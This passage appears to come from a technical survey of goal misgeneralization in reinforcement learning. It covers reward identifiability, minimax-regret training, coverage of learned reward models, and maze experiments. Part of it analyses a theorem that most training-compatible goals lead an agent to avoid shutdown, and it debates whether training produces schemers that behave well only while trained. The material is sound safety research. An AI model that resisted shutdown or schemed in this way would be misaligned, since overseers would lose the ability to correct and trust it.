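Suppose that in the new environment something sets a variable $Z$ to a fixed value $z$. The *preference gap* $\Delta$ is the expected utility of decision $d$ minus that of decision $d^*$, according to the agent's model. If the agent observes nothing else before it decides, the lowest gap that any admissible model allows is

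$$\min\Delta=P_d(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{d}[Y\mid z]-\Big(P_{d^*}(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y\mid z]+1-P_{d^*}(z)\Big)$$

where $P_d$ and $\mathbb{E}_d$ refer to the training environment under decision $d$. The first term is the least that $d$ can be worth. Cases where $Z$ had the value $z$ anyway count at their observed utility, and all the others count as 0, because nobody saw what they would have done at $z$. The bracket is the most that $d^*$ can be worth, with the unseen cases counted as 1. If the result is positive, the agent will not choose $d^*$. Otherwise, Bellot and colleagues prove that some admissible model prefers $d^*$ to $d$ or is at best indifferent, so the observer cannot rule it out by this comparison.

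In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and $Z$ is a patient's blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and a healthy outcome counts as 1. The system must then treat patients who all take a second drug, which sets $Z$ to 1. Two models fit the training data exactly. Each pair of numbers gives the outcome under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1.

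| Patient type | $Z$ in training | Outcomes in training | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The models must agree on types 1 and 4, for whom the drug changes nothing, but can differ on the other three types. An agent with model A chooses treatment 1 and an agent with model B chooses treatment 0. The formula also covers all the other admissible models. Treatment 1 is worth at least 0.4 and treatment 0 at most 0.8, so the gap in favour of treatment 1 can be as low as −0.4. The gap in favour of treatment 0 can be as low as −0.8, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

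The formula also shows how common the new condition must have been in training. Suppose $Z=z$ occurs with probability $p$ under both decisions, and $d$ beats $d^*$ by $a$ on average in those cases. The observer can rule out $d^*$ only if $p(1+a)>1$. At $p=0.9$, an advantage of a little over 0.11 is enough. At $p=0.5$ or below, no advantage is enough, because $a$ cannot exceed 1.

Knowing more about the agent or the environment narrows the range. Data from several training environments give tighter bounds, and so does knowing which variables affect which. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows some variable will behave differently but has no information about how, no training data can rule out any decision. A lower bound on the gap is the worst case over all admissible models, however contrived. Someone with good reason to think the agent's model is simple could predict more,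 but the added confidence would come from that assumption.

They also consider an agent that has learned a proxy $Y^*$ in place of the intended utility $Y$, so the observer is uncertain about its goal as well as its beliefs. If nothing connects $Y^*$ to $Y$, the observer can't rule anything out. Suppose instead that, in training, $Y^*$ is 1 with probability at least $\alpha$ when $Y$ is 1. For the medical system, the lower bounds on the gap are then $0.4\alpha-1$ in favour of treatment 1 and $0.2\alpha-1$ in favour of treatment 0. At $\alpha=0.9$ they are −0.64 and −0.82, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 when the goal is known. At $\alpha=0$ both are −1, the lowest value a gap can have.

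## How coverage and the choice of environments shrink the set

Adding more levels of a familiar kind doesn't shrink the region where the remaining goals disagree, but a single level from that region can identify the goal. In the coin example, "coin", "end" and "coin at the end" remain after three outcomes. Suppose the designer adds a level with a coin in the middle, and the agent takes the coin. If it gets a reward, only "coin" remains. If it doesn't, "end" and "coin at the end" remain, and a level with a gem at the end can separate them, because only "end" rewards reaching the gem.

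Mitchell's advice to test instances that split the version space leads to levels like these. *Concept Learning*, a set of university notes on his method, presents the advice as a way for a program to propose its own next problem. In the water-sport example, six hypotheses remain, and the example uses a day that three of them classify as positive.

A designer usually knows the intended goal, so the new level is there to teach it to the agent, which works only if the agent produces the outcome itself. Suppose a level has a coin in the middle and a gem at the end, and the agent runs past the coin to the gem and earns nothing. That rules out "end" but leaves both of the other goals, because the agent never learned whether the coin in the middle earns a reward.

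### Choosing environments to identify a goal

The reverse problem is to infer an existing agent's goal from its behaviour alone. One environment is seldom enough to identify it. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh describe a grid where a shortest path to square $x$ fits a reward for $x$ alone, but also fits a reward for $x$ plus a smaller one for square $y$. They let the experimenter move the walls. In one of their mazes, the agent goes to $y$ if $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4. The distances at which the agent switches from $x$ to $y$ indicate how much less $y$ is worth.

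They first suppose that the experimenter can build any environment on a fixed set of states, each with its own reward. Their method has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the candidates and lets the agent, in each state, either stay or switch to the partner state. Its choice shows which of the two is worth at least as much as the other. All the pairs fit into one environment, so each experiment halves the candidates.
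2. Measure the other states against these two. In each of them, the agent can stay for good, or take a gamble that leads for good to the worst state with probability $p$ and to the best with probability $1-p$. The experimenter adjusts $p$ by repeated halving until the agent is close to indifferent, and does so for all the states at once.

In the coin example, which has 18 outcomes, the first stage takes at most 5 experiments to find the best state and 5 to find the worst. Six more determine the other rewards to within 0.01, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so a million states would need 46 experiments instead of 16.

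No environment reveals the scale of the rewards or a constant added to all of them. Amin and Singh call this *representational unidentifiability* and consider it superficial, because goals that differ only in this way have the same optimal behaviour in every environment. A constant goal also fits any behaviour in any number of experiments, so they allow an algorithm to give a wrong answer when the agent has no preferences. They call the remaining ambiguity, which new environments can remove, *experimental unidentifiability*.

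Their rewards depend only on the state, so they do not have to deal with potential-based shaping. If rewards can depend on the whole transition, an experimenter cannot detect shaping by moving the walls, but can detect it by changing the discount factor. In the earlier corridor example, the coin was worth nothing and shaping gave 0.9, 0.8 and −2 for the three steps to the right, so every policy returned 0 at $\gamma=0.9$. With the same rewards and $\gamma=0.5$, walking to the coin returns 0.8 and pacing between squares 1 and 2 returns about 1.07, whereas an agent whose reward was zero everywhere would still be indifferent.

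In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that receive a bonus for acting randomly. They prove that such an agent's behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant.

Because real experimenters can't build every environment they would like, Amin and Singh also study an experimenter who must choose from a given collection. They measure progress by the volume of the set of consistent rewards. Their *greedy* method picks, at each step, the environment that is sure to remove the most volume whatever the agent does. An environment removes at least as much volume early on as it would later, and they use this to show that the greedy method needs at most about $7n$ environments to come within a thousandth of the starting volume of what the best plan guarantees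 with $n$.

They tested this on 10-by-10 grids where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The learner could place walls and watch the agent's full policy. With a single maze, even the best choice left an error of more than 5 on some square. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27 with greedy selection and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. Greedy selection had already reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. The random methods seemed to stop improving, possibly because typical random mazes provided no further information. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, and aims to find goals that carry over to new tasks.

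### How rare distinguishing levels can be

The designer needs to know how many distinguishing levels to include in training. Any positive share would be enough if training found an exactly optimal policy. Because it doesn't, Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat the size of the share as a variable. They define a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* as one in which a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Ordinary CoinRun has $\alpha=0$. The worrying case is an $\alpha$ near 0 with a $\beta$ near 1.

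Their first theorem concerns the standard method, which maximizes average return over the training distribution. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training may stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, one of these policies is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls short there under the intended goal by more than $\beta C$:

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})<\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})-\beta C$$

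The proof builds this policy level by level, which is possible because the policy sees which level it is on:

1. On each distinguishing level, choose a policy that is best for the proxy and has a regret above $C$ under the intended goal. One exists by definition.
2. On every other level, choose any policy that is best for the proxy. It is also best for the intended goal, so it costs nothing.
3. In training, the combined policy loses at most 1 on a share $\alpha$ of levels and nothing elsewhere. Its shortfall is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is within $\varepsilon$.
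4. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of levels.

With $\varepsilon=0.02$, $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.5$, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment.

The theorem doesn't imply that a larger $\alpha$ prevents the failure. A policy with a regret above $C$ on every distinguishing level loses more than $\alpha C$ in training, so training rules it out once $\alpha C\ge\varepsilon$, which here means $\alpha\ge 0.04$. But a policy can pursue the proxy on only some of these levels. At $\alpha=0.1$, it could do so on 40% of the distinguishing levels, with a regret of 0.5 each time, and still be within 0.02 of the best in training. If deployment consisted of only that 40%, it would lose 0.5 on average.

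What protects against this is coverage of each level separately. If no level is more than $\kappa$ times as likely in deployment as in training, then

$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})\le\kappa\,G^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}})\le\kappa\,\varepsilon$$

because each level's regret counts at most $\kappa$ times as much as before. For the CoinRun agents that saw a randomly placed coin in 2% of levels, $\kappa$ is 50 when every coin is random. The bound is 0.05 if training comes within 0.001 of the best return. It is 1, and so useless, if training comes only within 0.02. When $\alpha=0$, no finite $\kappa$ exists.

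### Minimizing the worst regret

An agent that always opens the red door has an average regret of only 0.01 if the coin is behind the green door in 1% of halls. On those halls its regret is 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose to train on whichever levels give the current policy the most regret. The objective is *minimax expected regret*. An adversary, which is a program that picks levels, chooses the distribution with the highest regret for each policy, and training looks for the policy whose highest regret is lowest:

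$$\min_\pi\max_\Lambda G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

According to their second theorem, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on the deployment distribution. This follows because regret in deployment can't exceed regret on the worst distribution, and the minimum is 0, since a policy that sees the level can be optimal on every level. A proxy can then guide the agent only if pursuing it loses at most $\varepsilon$ in return on every level. The theorem doesn't depend on $\alpha$ or on which proxies exist. They also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every possible distribution must be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum.

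The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, so it may not hold if deployment contains others. The bound of $\varepsilon$ also assumes that the adversary finds the distribution with the highest regret. If the adversary falls short of that regret by up to $\eta$, the bound weakens to $\varepsilon+\eta$.

The assumption that the policy sees the level matters more. Suppose a coin lies behind one of two identical closed doors and the agent may open only one. Its regret is then at least 0.5 on one of the two levels. Since the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.5, the objective does not push the agent to do better on any other level, even one where the coin is in plain view. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add this unavoidable regret to their bound and suggest refining the rule so that training continues to reduce regret on the remaining levels.

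Choosing levels where the agent's *return* is lowest, instead of levels where its regret is highest, does not work. The lowest returns come from unsolvable levels, where all policies are equally good. In a maze experiment, for most training distributions, about 80% of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The resulting agents failed even on familiar levels.

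### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated mouse in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. In each of three worlds, they varied the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels among the training levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual training levels | Distinguishing levels |
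|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | cheese in that corner | cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and chests | open chests, using up a key on each | collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The standard method was *domain randomization*, which draws every batch of levels from the fixed mixture. The other two methods trained on levels with high estimated regret. *Prioritized level replay*, in its PLR⊥ version, stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimates and trains the agent on those. It can only store levels that the mixture has produced. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels. In the main experiments these changes moved walls and starting positions, so they could produce variants of a distinguishing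 level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one.

Regret depends on the best possible return, which is normally unknown during training. The group estimated it either as the highest return the agent had ever achieved on the level or as the exact value, computed by a program that solved the level. The exact value stood in for a better estimator than any now available for complex tasks. In the keys world, the program compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests.

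Agents trained with domain randomization misgeneralized until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of levels in the corner and keys worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they went to the corner, took the dish or carried more keys than they could use, which shows that they had the skills but the wrong goal. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly at 1%, and some at smaller shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three worlds at every share above zero. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule, since domain randomization needed about five times that share in the corner and keys worlds.

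At the lowest share, one level in 100,000 is distinguishing. If each of 256 parallel copies of the game gets a fresh level in every batch, a run of 200 million steps covers about 1.6 million levels, of which about 16 are distinguishing. Regret-based methods can use these few levels because they replay levels on which the agent does badly.

Longer training also helps, as the first theorem would suggest, because it should shrink $\varepsilon$. In the dish world, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods had done within 200 million.

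The thresholds also depend on how the agent sees the maze. In the dish world, the dish had six input channels and the cheese had one. When each had one channel, all the methods were fairly robust even at small shares. Giving the dish more channels made domain randomization much more likely to misgeneralize but made little difference to the regret-based methods. The mixture of levels was the same in both cases, so $\alpha$ alone doesn't determine where the failure starts.

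The group tested agents in a single maze, moving the cheese to each of 122 positions in turn. Agents trained with the more advanced methods handled more of the positions, but some still failed at isolated ones. This is consistent with the theory, because a real adversary may not find every bad level.

### The failure with keys and chests

In the keys world, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it estimated regret from the agent's own best past return. The adversary favoured distinguishing levels in the other worlds but not in this one.

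The estimate goes wrong because the agent seldom does well by chance on these levels, which have only 3 chests instead of the usual 10. Suppose an agent pursues keys and has never opened more than one chest on some level, so its best past return there is about 1. If it still opens one chest each time, its estimated regret is about 0, while its true regret is close to 2. The adversary then drops the level as though the agent had mastered it.

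A level on which the agent has always failed therefore looks the same as a level that can't be solved. This error is especially harmful when a proxy goal keeps the agent from ever stumbling on the intended behaviour, because it hides the levels that would correct the goal. ACCEL suffered more from the error than PLR⊥ did, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect this is because ACCEL has more freedom to alter levels. ACCEL succeeded in the same world when it used exact regret, so the estimate caused the failure. To improve the estimate, they suggest training a second agent to find out how much return is possible, or using a network's predictions of future reward.

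### Coverage when the reward is learned

In the cases so far, the reward was correct in every situation the agent met. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a *reward model* learns from people's judgements, and the agent then trains on the model's scores. The model usually has a small average error on its training data. Whether that error is small enough depends on which situations the agent reaches.

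*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a standard measure of this, the *concentrability coefficient*. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the data made up of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of a policy's time spent on it. The coefficient $C^\pi$ is the smallest number for which

$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C^\pi\quad\text{for every }s\text{ and }a$$

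It does for states and actions what $\kappa$ does for levels. A small $C^\pi$ means that the data cover everything the policy $\pi$ does.

Suppose the learned reward $\hat R$ differs from the intended reward by $\delta$ on average over the data. Its average error over what a policy does is then at most $C^\pi\delta$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the intended goal and $\hat\pi$ the best for the learned one. The learned reward may underrate $\pi^*$ by $C^{\pi^*}\delta$ and overrate $\hat\pi$ by $C^{\hat\pi}\delta$, and it ranks $\hat\pi$ at least as high as $\pi^*$. The agent's loss, in reward per step, is therefore at most

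$$(C^{\pi^*}+C^{\hat\pi})\,\delta$$

The first coefficient can be small because people demonstrated good behaviour, but the second depends on a policy that doesn't exist until the agent has optimized the learned reward.

In the hall with three doors, the intended rewards are (1, 1, 0) for red, blue and green. Suppose 99.9% of the data come from the red and blue doors and 0.1% from the green one, and the reward model learns (1, 1, 5). Its average error is 0.005, which would pass most tests. The best policy under the learned reward always opens the green door and earns an intended reward of 0. That policy's coefficient is 1,000, so the bound allows an error of 5 and doesn't rule out this mistake. If 10% of the data had come from the green door, the same average error would have limited the mistake there to 0.05, and the agent would have chosen red or blue.

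The relaxed set of goals, which tolerates an average error of $\delta$, includes goals that are wrong by any amount $M$ about events that make up at most a fraction $\delta/M$ of the data. Ordinary accuracy figures can't reveal such a goal, and optimization steers the agent towards the events that the goal overrates. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot went wrong in this way when it moved the spoon to places where the data had almost no examples.

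*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) makes the coverage assumption explicit. A reward model trained only on the behaviour of poor policies is not guaranteed to recognize good behaviour. The analysis therefore assumes that the starting policy, a model already tuned on examples, covers both the policy that training aims to match and all policies close to the starting one. A penalty keeps the trained policy near the starting policy. With more training steps and a weaker penalty, the agent optimizes better, but the coverage coefficient grows, and so does the effect of every error in the reward. Designers can collect data from the places the new policy visits, which shrinks the set of goals, or keep the policy where the data are, which leaves the set unchanged but avoids the states where the goals diverge.

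### Making the levels and scoring them

All of this requires someone to produce distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume that anyone can name the proxy in advance, but they do assume that training can include such levels once the adversary finds them, and they suggest simulators and models that generate environments as sources. In the main experiments, the regret-based methods had nothing to amplify when the mixture contained no distinguishing levels. ACCEL succeeded even at $\alpha=0$ when its random changes could move the cheese or alter the numbers of keys and chests, but the designers had chosen to let those features vary. Nobody would think to vary every feature of a realistic environment, and a level generator that always puts two things together can't produce a level that separates them.

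Reweighting the available levels doesn't help resolve the goal-environment ambiguity in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, because the two goals agree on every level. To tell the goals apart, the designer needs a situation outside those levels.

The other requirement is that the reward be correct on the new levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume. If it is wrong there, a regret-maximizing adversary could make matters worse. For example, if a scoring fault gave 10 points for touching a certain wall, an agent that pursued the intended goal instead would have high regret on levels with that wall. The adversary would show it more and more of those levels, which would efficiently train it to touch the wall.

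The engineer who labels code faces both requirements at once, because the code that would separate the two goals is the code the engineer labels wrongly. Someone could plant subtle flaws and so know the right label, but this works only for the kinds of flaw people know how to plant. The labels would still not separate the two goals on other flaws.

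## How training arrives at one member of the set

When no available level separates two goals, we can't predict what the trained agent will do where they disagree without an account of how training selects one member of the set. The simplest account is that training picks a member at random.

### A random draw and the shutdown theorem

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training draws the agent's goal uniformly from the training-compatible set, meaning the goals for which the trained agent takes a best action in every visited state. They then place the agent in a new state $s_{\text{new}}$, where one action shuts it down and leads with certainty to a terminal state $s_{\text{term}}$, which the agent can visit only once. The other actions lead to other new states, some of which are *recurrent*, meaning that the agent has a policy that is certain to return to them.

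A goal in this setting is a list of rewards, one for each state. The *orbit* of a goal consists of every list one can make by shuffling its entries without leaving the training-compatible set. For a recurrent state $s_{\text{rec}}$, let $V$ be the expected discounted number of visits under a policy that goes there and keeps returning:

$$V=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{1}(s_t=s_{\text{rec}})\Big]$$

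A recurrent state qualifies if the agent can reach it from $s_{\text{new}}$ and $V>1$. If $n$ states qualify, then in every orbit at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. The proof swaps two rewards:

1. Suppose shutdown is optimal for some goal. Shutting down returns $\gamma r(s_{\text{term}})$, and going to $s_{\text{rec}}$ and returning there yields at least $\gamma V r(s_{\text{rec}})$. Since $V>1$, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than $s_{\text{rec}}$.
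2. Swap the rewards of the two states. The larger reward now belongs to the state that the agent can revisit, so shutdown is no longer optimal.
3. There are $n$ such swaps, one for each qualifying state. A swap with state A leaves A with a higher reward than any other qualifying state, and a swap with B does the same for B, so different swaps never produce the same goal.
4. Each goal that favours shutdown is therefore matched with $n$ goals that don't, and no goal is counted twice.

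Step 1 needs the shutdown state to have a positive reward. If both rewards are 0, the swap changes nothing.

Suppose the agent can shut down or walk into one of two rooms and stay there, with $\gamma=0.9$. Staying in a room with reward 1 gives $V=1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$, while shutdown gives its reward only once. (All three options are discounted by one further step, which doesn't change their ranking.) Let the rewards of the three states be 1, 2 and 30 in some order. Shutdown is best only if its reward is 30, because staying in the better room is then worth 20. This happens in two of the six arrangements, so exactly 2/3 of the goals avoid shutdown. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, all six goals avoid shutdown, which is consistent with the theorem because it gives only a minimum.

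The result depends heavily on the assumption that no reward is negative. With rewards of −1, −2 and −30, shutdown is best in four of the six arrangements, because a small penalty received once is better than a penalty at every step. Designers often penalize agents for each step, and the theorem does not cover goals that include such a penalty.

The discount factor must also be high enough for $V$ to exceed 1. If the agent cannot enter a room before its tenth step and then stays there, the room qualifies when $\gamma$ is above about 0.825. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $V$ grows without limit for every recurrent state, so more distant states qualify and the share of goals that avoid shutdown can rise.

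The theorem also assumes that the agent cannot get from $s_{\text{new}}$ to any state it visited in training. Training constrains the rewards of visited states, so a swap involving one of them could produce a goal outside the set. The shutdown state must be new for the same reason, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that experienced shutdown in training. The argument also requires that the new states be unreachable from the training states, as the example of the hall with three doors showed.

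Even if all this holds, the theorem counts arrangements of rewards and doesn't measure which goals training favours. The count becomes a probability only if training is as likely to produce a goal as its swapped versions. Suppose that each swapped goal is at least $w$ times as likely as the original. The same matching then shows that the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least

$$\frac{nw}{nw+1}$$

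With 99 qualifying states, this is 99% if $w=1$ but about 9% if $w=1/1024$. Krakovna and Kramar don't estimate anything like $w$. They list the random draw among their simplifying assumptions, along with the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all, and call for work on relaxing these assumptions and on how likely they are to hold.

### What a count can show

A *counting argument* is an inference from "most possible results have this property" to "training will probably produce one that does". Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reject such arguments in an AI Optimists blog post, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which responds to a report by Joe Carlsmith on *schemers*, AI systems that behave well in training as a means to some other end. The argument they reject is that a very wide range of goals could motivate scheming, while a system that does well without scheming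 needs a fairly specific goal, so training should be expected to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction in another case. In one experiment, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get the 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits, and almost none of these functions get even half of the other problems right. By this count, the network should fail on new problems, but networks trained on this task do generalize.

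Networks can represent the bad functions, even though ordinary training doesn't usually produce them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples, and these reached nearly perfect accuracy in training but less than 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached 98.5% on the same test.

Several people replied that the mistake is to count functions. A simple function corresponds to many more settings of a network's parameters than a complicated one, so if we count settings instead, we should expect networks to generalize. Some of them added that, even counting this way, most of the goals that do well in training are not the ones people want. Another participant pointed out that putting the coin at a random place in a few percent of CoinRun levels was enough to make agents seek it. The agents did not learn any of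 the vast number of strange goals that also fit those levels.

The addition result is strong evidence against a uniform draw over functions, but much weaker evidence that training favours the *intended* goal, because the new addition problems resembled the old ones. The CoinRun agent's behaviour was also far from a random draw, yet the agent went to the wrong place.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) traces the difficulty to the choice of what to count, and illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, one chooses a random chord of a circle that has an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a random radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random in the disk.

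The coin example has the same problem. After its three outcomes, a uniform draw from the remaining conjunctions picks "coin" with probability 1/3, while a uniform draw from all the remaining sets of outcomes picks it with probability 1/32,768. If the goal is instead a point on a segment of the line $w_c+w_e=1$, the probability of drawing exactly (1, 0) is zero. The agent's experience fits "coin" equally well in all three cases.

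According to the post, counting arguments still provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how systems are actually trained. One reader objects that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space not designed to favour them. The author replies that very few of the possible sets of DNA for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't hard to find a selection process that reliably produces legs. So we can't infer how likely a process is to produce an outcome just from the share of the space that outcome occupies.

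Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right thing to count. They hold a view they call *goal reductionism*, in which a network learns many habits that depend on context, and "goal" is a label people give to some patterns of behaviour. If so, it is backwards to draw a reward vector first and derive behaviour from it. They estimate a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less that scheming emerges spontaneously. Refuting the counting argument does not by itself justify a figure that low, since it only removes one reason to expect schemers. Their other reasons, such as networks' bias towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, are brief and rest on evidence from tasks much simpler than scheming.

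### Simplicity and volume

One can weight each function by how often a network with random parameters happens to compute it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, call this probability the prior $P(f)$. If a learner samples parameters at random and keeps only those that fit the training set $S$ perfectly, the probability that it ends up with a function $f$ from the version space $U(S)$ is

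$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{\sum_{f'\in U(S)}P(f')}$$

Training data remove functions from the set but don't change the relative weights of those that remain, so any preference among them comes from the prior.

They studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, which gives 128 possible input combinations and $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible functions. They measured a function's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten the list of its 128 outputs, and found that $P(f)$ falls roughly exponentially as complexity rises. A weak preference for simplicity would not be enough to offset the number of functions, which also grows exponentially with complexity.

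When they trained on 64 of the inputs and tested on the other 64, about $2\times10^{19}$ functions fitted the training data. A learner that chose uniformly among them did no better than chance. A network with a strong simplicity bias did much better when the target function was simple. The same kind of network did significantly worse on simple targets when the group started it from larger random weights, which weakens the bias. Neither version did well on very complex targets. Because the group varied the bias and kept the architecture fixed, this is better evidence that the bias affects success than a correlation between simplicity and success would be.

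Real networks are trained by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which adjusts the parameters in many small steps that reduce the error, rather than by random sampling. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) compared how often SGD reaches each function with how often random sampling would. The two correlated closely, though differences remained that depended on the training settings. Both papers are about classification, so applying their results to goals is an extrapolation.

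*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 post, makes that extrapolation. If a network had three parameters and a goal fixed one of them, the networks with that goal would fill a plane. A goal that fixed two would leave only a line, which training is less likely to reach. With parameters written in bits, a goal that takes ten more bits to specify than another occupies 1/1,024 as much of the parameter space.

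The post suggests that this is why CoinRun agents learned "go to the end" rather than "pick up the coin and go to the end", and why the agent in Monster Gridworld kept collecting shields instead of tracking whether any monsters were left. It proposes some tests that had not been run, such as slightly altering a trained network, retraining it a few hundred times and examining the spread of the results. In reply, one reader suspects that the order in which a network learns things matters more than the volume they occupy.

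Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, connect volume and order in a theory of reinforcement learning. They study an idealized learner that assigns probabilities to policies and updates them with experience. Leaving out smaller terms, the weight of a region of parameter space after $n$ episodes is $e^{-F}$, where

$$F\approx n\beta G+\lambda\log n$$

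Here $G$ is the regret of the best policy in the region, $\beta$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*, which is low if many nearby parameter settings do almost as well and high if the parameters have to be set precisely.

Suppose $\beta=1$, a crude policy has a regret of 0.1 and $\lambda=20$, and a better policy has a regret of 0.02 and $\lambda=60$. The crude policy has more weight until about 4,200 episodes, after which the better one does. As in Marty and colleagues' compression theory, if two goals earn the same reward on every training level, their policies have the same regret, and the one with the lower $\lambda$ keeps more weight however long training lasts. If the goals differ only on a small share of levels, the policy for the intended goal has only slightly lower regret, so the change may come very late.

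The group tested the prediction in a small gridworld where an agent learned to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight for the cheese. At each change, regret fell rapidly and the estimate of $\lambda$ rose rapidly. The agent therefore pursued something like a proxy for a time, although the cheese was away from the corner in most of its training episodes.

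This supports the theory, but only in one small environment. The theorem also describes an idealized learning process rather than SGD, and Elliott and colleagues treat that process as only a partial model of real training. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* describes a similar sequence in a game, where an agent first chopped down trees regardless of how many were left and later only if more than six remained.

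Belrose and Pope point out that "simple goals are likely" is true by definition if "simple" means "short to describe in a language that gives likely things short descriptions". Measuring complexity with a compression method, as Mingard and colleagues do, avoids this circularity. This is harder to do for a goal such as "take the coin", whose description length depends on whether the network already represents coins.

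Belrose and Pope add a parody of the simplicity argument, in which a network outputs a constant outside its training set because constants are simple. This parody is less convincing than the one about counting, because the network would need a way to recognize its training set, and that would take up much of the description. *Simplicity arguments for scheming* mentions the finding that random parameters favour simple functions, but its author had not investigated it in depth.

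### Salience and training history

Brown and Young tried to predict the choices of their maze agents from a description of each agent's training. The mazes were random 8-by-8 grids. An agent earned 1 for reaching its goal object and lost 0.1 for each step before that. An episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached the object. The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, ring and diamond). Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps.

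The 108 agents described earlier trained in one or two stages, in mazes where the goal was the only object. Brown and Young trained another 190 with a *distractor*, a second object that had no effect on reward, in at least some of the mazes. They tested all 298 agents on the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes. They ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded which object, if any, the agent reached first.

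They fitted each agent's object scores to three quarters of the pairs, using the Bradley–Terry model. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs whose two rates differed by at least 10 percentage points.

The cross had the most influence on the agents' choices, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least. Shape usually outweighed colour, but there were exceptions. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

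Earlier goals also affected the final preferences. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited how much it came to value the new one. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two goals often changed the final preferences if the goals shared a feature, but made little difference if they did not.

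### Training as a projection

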